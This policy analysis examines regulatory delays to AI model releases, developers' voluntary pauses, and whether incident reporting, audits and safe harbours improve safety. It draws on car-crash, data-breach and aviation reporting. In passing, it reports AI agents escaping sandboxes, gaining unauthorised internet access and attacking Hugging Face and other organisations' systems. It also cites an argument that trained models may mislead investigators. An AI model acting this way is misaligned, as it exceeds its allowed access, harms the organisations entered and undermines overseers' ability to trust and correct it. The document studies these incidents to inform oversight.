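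If a regulator decides after launch that a model's training was unlawful, the developer may have to retrain the model or delete it. Holding the model back from Europe can therefore look safer, even if the company thinks it would probably win a dispute with the regulator. GovAI found that images, audio and live video seemed to face greater barriers than text.

The UK kept broadly similar data-protection law after leaving the EU, but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of what the rules mean. Other differences between the two markets, such as the number of languages, may also have contributed. Still, the comparison suggests that how regulators behave can matter as much as the text of a law.

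Smith argues against Britain's plan to inspect AI companies, citing the 7 per cent figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying British access to frontier models". The figure is weak support for that argument, because most of the regulatory delays came from privacy law, which has little to do with inspecting a developer's security, and there were none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, draws a more modest conclusion, asking policymakers to consider delays as one factor when they design and apply AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

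### What the study could have missed

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, when the Commission could not yet enforce them. The absence of delays is therefore weak evidence about what happens once companies can be fined. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

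The reasons for a delay are also harder to check than the dates, because they often come from the company, which may have its own motives. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could handle images from the EU and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, while it was arguing with European regulators over training on its users' posts. Meta may well have been telling the truth, but the statement also put pressure on the regulators. A company short of chips also has a motive to blame a law instead of its own planning.

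The sample also could not include models that companies never planned because they expected legal trouble. It covers only four companies and leaves out products built on top of models. Apple, which is not one of the four, held back AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

Because the study compares Europe with the US, it would also miss any delay that affected both equally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one process for assessing and reducing risk that covers both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. If this process added two weeks to a launch, customers in Paris and San Francisco would both get the model two weeks late, and the comparison would show no delay. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the problem could grow as American states adopt rules that resemble Europe's.

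### Evidence since August 2026

The AI Act is not publicly known to have delayed any release since enforcement began on 2 August. The AI Office has sent requests for information since then, but a company can answer questions about one model while it launches another. Four months is a short period, and a developer might postpone a European launch without announcing it.

The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train a model. AIAL, a Dublin research group, found 39 such summaries and thought that about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If that preliminary count is right, roughly a third of the models that needed a summary lacked one. Their developers had apparently released them anyway, so the requirement was not delaying them. This may only mean that companies did not expect a fine in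 the first week of enforcement.

The Commission's limited capacity may also explain why little has changed so far. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Because the Act does not make every developer wait for the Commission's permission, the small staff is less likely to delay releases.

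### Four causes of a late release

GovAI's regulatory category covers rules that clearly forbid a release and rules whose meaning is unclear. Two other causes of delay, export or security controls and a company's own safety decisions, became more prominent in 2026.

| Cause | Why the model is late or unavailable | What ends the wait | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The law forbids the service until the company complies | Compliance, or a change in the law | Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek |
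| Legal uncertainty | The company can't tell whether the release is lawful | Guidance, a court ruling or a decision to take the risk | Meta's image model in 2024 |
| Export or security control | A government restricts who may use the model | A licence, or withdrawal of the order | The US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Company's safety decision | The developer thinks its safeguards are inadequate | Better safeguards, or a lower standard | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra |

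Policymakers need to know which cause applies because each has a different remedy. Clearer guidance on training data would have helped with many of the delays in GovAI's study, but it would not have restored access to Fable 5.

The US order came in June, after the study period ended, but GovAI mentions it and suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. That inference is reasonable, but one case can't establish a trend. The study's method would also have missed the shutdown, because Americans and Europeans lost the models at the same time.

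Limited releases are harder to classify. GovAI notes that several models in early 2026, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations. A European bank that can't get such a model may blame European law, even though the developer has also withheld it from most American banks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases.

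### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work twice within about five weeks. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed this to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it would hold back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't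 quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

An 11-day pause in training might delay a launch by 11 days if every later step depended on the interrupted work, or not at all if the team had time to spare or other work to do. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence of a delayed release than the pause.

No reporting or approval law is known to have required either decision, so both count as the company's own safety choices. But OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Attorneys general were already investigating it, and it announced the delay the day before technology executives met President Trump. A lawsuit or a threat of new rules can slow a release without requiring the company to wait, and outsiders can rarely tell how much such pressure contributed.

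On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. This self-imposed form of prior approval can cause the same kind of delay as a government licence, but the company can waive it.

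Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about this weakness in early September, after the first round of slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability would also help customers, since a business planning around a new model could at least find out what had to happen before its release.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

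On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, when a model learns from a vast collection of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards rules that he wants in law. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends.

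Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a median effect of only two to three days on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

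These claims are compatible because they are about different delays. Anthropic's next product could reach customers up to six weeks late, or later if the delay grows, but its researchers can keep improving their methods and working with existing models in the meantime, so the field as a whole loses much less time. The two-to-three-day figure comes from a simulation of future progress and is not an estimate of how late the next Claude will be.

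The same group compared the delay with a "waiting period", during which a developer may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei proposes a legally required one of 60 to 90 days. The estimates assume that the waiting periods stay in place as AI speeds up its own development.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
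| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months |

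A law that made developers wait before using a new model for research could slow AI development considerably without delaying any public release, because developers could sell the model during the wait. Such a law could leave customers largely unaffected.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether Anthropic's delay is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and was going to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Neither had evidence from inside the company. An independent evaluator with access to the company's training schedule could check fairly easily.

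### Why a report should delay a release less than an approval

A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, so a developer can release a model as soon as it is ready and keep it on sale while reporting any incident. Under an approval rule such as the MONITOR Act's, developers must wait for a decision before releasing any advanced model, including one that would never have caused trouble.

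How long it waits depends on when the review starts and how many models are ahead of it. Suppose that a developer's own final tests take 30 days and the regulator's review takes 45:

- If both start on the same day, approval delays the release by 15 days.
- If the regulator starts only after the tests are finished, the delay is 45 days.
- If it also has three other models to review first, one at a time, the delay is 180 days.

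The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why staffing matters. An office the size of the EU's evaluation unit might handle a few models a year but struggle if several developers applied in the same month. Developers would also have to plan for a refusal or a request for more tests.

A reporting duty can still slow a release indirectly. The engineers who investigate an incident may also be preparing the next model, and a report may lead a regulator to restrict the product. A company might also hold back an agent it expects to cause reportable incidents. In those cases the underlying problem causes most of the delay, and postponing the model may be the right decision.

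The GDPR accounts for most of the regulatory delays that GovAI found, even though it does not generally require a regulator to approve a model. A developer can comply with a reporting duty after the launch, but has to follow rules about training data before the model is finished. A vague rule about how a company must build a model can therefore delay a release more than a clear approval process with a short deadline.

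### Where audits fall

An audit's effect on release dates depends on whether the release has to wait for it. Illinois' yearly audit covers the company rather than each model, so a developer can release a model between audits. Apart from the staff time it takes, the audit should delay releases little more than a reporting duty does.

An outside evaluation of each model before release, which the EU Code of Practice asks for in some cases, is closer to an approval. A developer that waited until its model was ready to open a 20-working-day public call for evaluators could lose four weeks, but it might lose no time if it opened the call during training. Evaluators who already work inside the company should be faster than new ones because they would not have to learn its systems from scratch.

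An audit is effectively an approval requirement if the auditor can also stop the release. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over the judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Neither the company nor the regulator can predict how long those disputes will take.

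| Duty | Does the release have to wait? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | No | Usually none |
| Document published with the model | Until the document is ready | Small if the developer prepares it early |
| Yearly audit of the company | No | Usually none |
| Outside evaluation of each model | Until the evaluation ends | Days to weeks, depending on when it starts |
| Government approval | Until the regulator agrees | Depends on staffing, deadlines and disputes |

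This ranking is inferred from how the duties work. No published study appears to compare AI release dates under a reporting duty with dates under an approval rule, and the best data end before the EU could enforce the AI Act. GovAI found no clear delays caused by the Act in its first ten months. That finding and the missing training summaries are consistent with the ranking but don't test it directly.

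Legislators who want to require approval without open-ended delays could give the regulator a fixed deadline and let it start its review during training. They would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Letting the developer go ahead would protect it from a slow regulator, but an understaffed regulator might then let through a model that it had not examined.

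## Whether reporting and audit duties improve safety

Reporting and audit duties are worth their costs only if they lead to fewer or less serious incidents. No published study appears to have measured this for AI, and it is early to try. California's reporting duty has been in force for less than a year, no event has clearly met its definition of a reportable incident, and Illinois' audits do not start until 2028. For now, the evidence comes from what followed the 2026 incidents and from older reporting schemes in other fields.

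A report can prevent harm only if someone detects the incident, reports it truthfully and investigates the cause. Investigators must then draw a lesson that others can use, and developers must act on it. For illustration, if a developer detected half its incidents and each of the other four steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, about 33 per cent of incidents would lead to a fix. Perfectly truthful reporting would raise that to 36 per cent, while detecting three-quarters of incidents would raise it to 49 per cent.

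### Where the chain broke in 2026

Detection was probably the weakest step. OpenAI, for example, took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. A duty to monitor agents and search their logs would improve detection more than a reporting deadline would.

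The first accounts were also incomplete. Anthropic corrected its July report in September, so a regulator who closed the case in August would have had the wrong explanation.

Unlike plane crash investigators, people investigating AI incidents also have to consider whether the system they are examining is misleading them. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this.

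Before the summer, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. Companies could not have used it to warn each other about the faulty tests at Irregular until somebody noticed them.

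Publishing a lesson does not guarantee that anyone will apply it. In August, METR traced the Hugging Face attack partly to impossible tasks, yet in October Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task while they had access to live websites. Trajectory may have wanted to see how agents handle such a task, but by then it had good reason to contain them first.

It is harder to judge whether developers have fixed their own failures. OpenAI added safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, yet in September one of its research models gained limited internet access. The company may not have repaired its containment, or better monitoring may have caught something it would have missed in July. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the repairs that would show which explanation is right. GovAI has recommended that someone follow up on promised fixes, which would help fill this gap, and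 the American car regulator provides an example of what such follow-up can involve.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

On 29 June 2021 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered 108 manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving (Jones Day, *Hands Off No More*, 2021). Before that, the agency had limited sources of timely crash notices, and these were generally inconsistent between manufacturers (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). The order covers driverless systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

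NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has several features that the American AI laws lack:

- It covers prototypes as well as vehicles on sale.
- The deadline runs from the moment a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts.
- A driverless car's crash is reportable if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000, and sometimes if it is less.
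- NHTSA publishes the reports, and companies can ask it to withhold only three fields.

The amendment in force since 16 June 2025 relaxed some of the duties. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they report less serious ones monthly. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because someone towed the car away. Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), since one of President Trump's transition teams had reportedly recommended scrapping it. But it complained that many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes and that the changes did not address this.

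NHTSA expects the industry to file 3,704 reports a year on driver-assistance systems, about ten a day. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, objects that this estimate is too low and leaves out the analysis companies must do. The group has an interest in a high figure, but its point about analysis is reasonable, because companies have to establish whether the system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash.

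The reports cannot show whether the order has made roads safer. Companies do not have to say how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. If one company reports 40 crashes in ten million miles and another reports ten in one million, the first has more crashes but less than half the crash rate. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. AI regulators could make it possible to calculate incident rates by asking for the number of agent runs as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic's first three incidents are much easier to interpret with its figure of 141,006 test runs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists evaluating safety measures and estimating insurance risks among the uses of incident data, and both are difficult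 without knowing the number of runs.

A legal deadline has not always produced prompt reports either. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that September, identifies more than 120 potentially late reports and asks Tesla to list any crashes it learned about from customers' claims but never reported. The letter makes no finding, but it shows a regulator checking a company's reports against outside information. Such checks are easier with cars because a crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and often an insurance claim, while an agent's intrusion may leave no trace that the victim recognises.

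### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. The company gave the agency the full video that day but filed a written report that omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The ten-day report also omitted it. The first report to describe the dragging came on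 3 November, a month after the crash.

Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, separately, a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was part of a deal that lets Cruise avoid prosecution if it complies for three years. A search of its older reports found four others that needed more detail. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to submit a plan to correct its reporting, meet officials every 90 days, and regularly report its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and progress against its own safety benchmarks. AI regulators could impose these terms on a developer that had promised to repair its sandbox.

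The physical fix came sooner, in November 2023, when Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. The written reports contributed little to this, since they left out the behaviour that needed fixing. The video mattered more, which is a good argument for requiring AI developers to preserve and hand over logs. NHTSA had demanded a written account of the events before, during and after the crash, so leaving out that behaviour was plainly a breach. California's AI form requires much less, so a developer could leave out a comparable detail with less risk.

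### Data-breach notification and identity theft

Breach-notification laws have the most thorough statistical record. The 50 American states adopted them at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used federal data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) extended the period to about 20 years and examined the laws' provisions separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity-theft reports had followed a similar path before the adoption.

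| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Company must also notify the attorney general | −9.6% |
| Company must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The law covers encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Notice has a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Company must give notice even if it judges the risk to be low | +4.9% |

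These estimates come from a short run of data and count only reported thefts. The comparison states matched least well overall in the analysis of deadlines. By contrast, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches under these laws and no later fall in the misuse of data. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, and together they support a modest benefit at best.

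One reason to doubt that reporting duties improve safety is that customers may not punish a company for a breach. In 2014 Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain, disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 of its stores that had a branch of its main rival within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores near a rival should have lost more business, but the researchers found no such difference over 20 weeks. Their sales estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a fall of roughly 16 per cent. Their estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a relative drop of more than about 5 per cent unlikely.

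Some of this may not carry over to AI. A person who hears about a breach can freeze their credit, but the state AI laws do not require developers to warn the organisations whose systems their agents enter. The catastrophes that those laws mainly address are also too rare to be counted and studied in the way that identity theft has been.

The result for attorneys general is encouraging because they can investigate and sue. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will send incident reports to its attorney general. The last row of the table concerns notices to consumers, who may ignore them if they get too many, so it may not count against near-miss reporting. Kesari suggests that the result in that row may also arise because a company usually has to investigate a breach to show that it qualifies for a state's low-risk exemption, and that work may improve its security. An AI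 law could similarly excuse a developer from a full report on a minor event if it kept a written investigation that an auditor could inspect.

### The evidence for audits

Direct evidence that audits prevent harm is thinner. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and others that found companies improved their security after learning of their own vulnerabilities. This supports auditing, at least when the auditor finds a specific problem that the company can fix. But New York City's experience with hiring tools is a warning, because few employers published an audit and the city barely checked.

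An AI audit could help by testing whether monitors notice an escaped agent, comparing an incident report with the logs, and checking later whether a repair works. Illinois will require a yearly review of whether a company followed its own framework, but that review might do none of these things.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

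The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential scheme for reporting such errors. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they have not committed another in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

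The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI, credits much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of accidents and incidents. This is plausible, and the Dulles case shows how a shared report could have saved lives. But better engines, navigation and training also made flying safer, and there was no similar country without a reporting culture to compare against, so nobody can say how many lives the confidential scheme has saved.

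The scheme also relies on individuals. A pilot knows what went wrong in the cockpit and has a personal licence to protect. In AI, the developer, a company with lawyers, holds the logs. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is an engineer who sees an agent leave its sandbox, so a confidential channel for developers' staff might transfer better than one for developers. Lessons may also go out of date faster in AI, because a developer can replace a model within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. Lessons about errors in setting up tests should stay relevant for longer, since those errors caused problems with several companies' models.

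### Should a report protect the company that files it?

Developers have a reason to be vague, since a candid report can help plaintiffs and prosecutors, as Hoefer warns. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

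Critics of immunity worry that it would weaken developers' incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose that better containment would cost a developer $2 million and remove a 10 per cent chance of an attack for which it would owe $50 million in damages. The expected saving is $5 million, so the containment is worth buying. If the developer could escape all the damages by filing a prompt report, its only financial reason to buy the containment would be to protect its reputation, and the Home Depot study suggests that this may not be enough.

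Legislators do not have to choose between full liability and none.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The public and competitors reading the report | Regulators can use the report against the company |
| Limits on use | Officials or opponents using the report itself as evidence | They can bring a case with evidence from elsewhere |
| Full immunity | Penalties and damages for the reported event | Very little, unless the law excludes late or false reports |

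California, New York and Illinois provide confidentiality for reports, which does little to reassure a company worried about the state itself. Australia is considering limits on how reports can be used, which would preserve most of the incentive to prevent harm. In the example, if these limits reduced expected damages by a fifth, to $4 million, containment would still be worth $2 million. The limits could make some deserving claims harder to prove, though a duty to preserve logs would reduce that problem.

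Full immunity is hard to justify once somebody has been harmed, and even the FAA's generous scheme excludes accidents. Immunity makes more sense for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate and the report is useful mainly for its lesson. A reasonable law might waive penalties for a near miss if the developer reports it promptly and completely, restrict how early reports on other incidents can be used, and leave victims' claims unaffected.

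Prosecutors can also reward candour afterwards. When they settled with Cruise, they took into account that it had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings and made witnesses available. This approach keeps the deterrent, but a company cannot know in advance how much credit it will get. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which is sensible because there is little evidence about how AI developers would respond. A pilot could show whether reports arrive sooner and contain more, but only if officials record how quickly reports arrive and how much they contain before it begins.

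### Is voluntary disclosure enough?

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their incidents, which contained far more than any state form requires. Anthropic also revised its own explanation in a way that made its models look worse. A company that files only what the law requires might not have done so.

The detailed reports came from companies that chose to write them. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper asked, and OpenAI took about a month to tell Services Australia about a breach that its security team had already written up. If California is right about how many escapes OpenAI never made public, the detailed reports are a poor guide to what companies leave out.

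The car industry's experience suggests that a legal duty would improve incident reporting without making it reliable. NHTSA's order replaced patchy notices with a common form, but Cruise still filed an incomplete account and the agency later had to question Tesla about late reports. The duty did give officials a standard for judging both companies and the power to penalise them.

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had voluntarily and publicly disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. This benefit of voluntary disclosure could easily be lost under the state AI laws. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to California officials, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered might still not know. By contrast, NHTSA posts new crash reports every month, so a carmaker can read about a rival's failure and check its own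 vehicles for the same fault.
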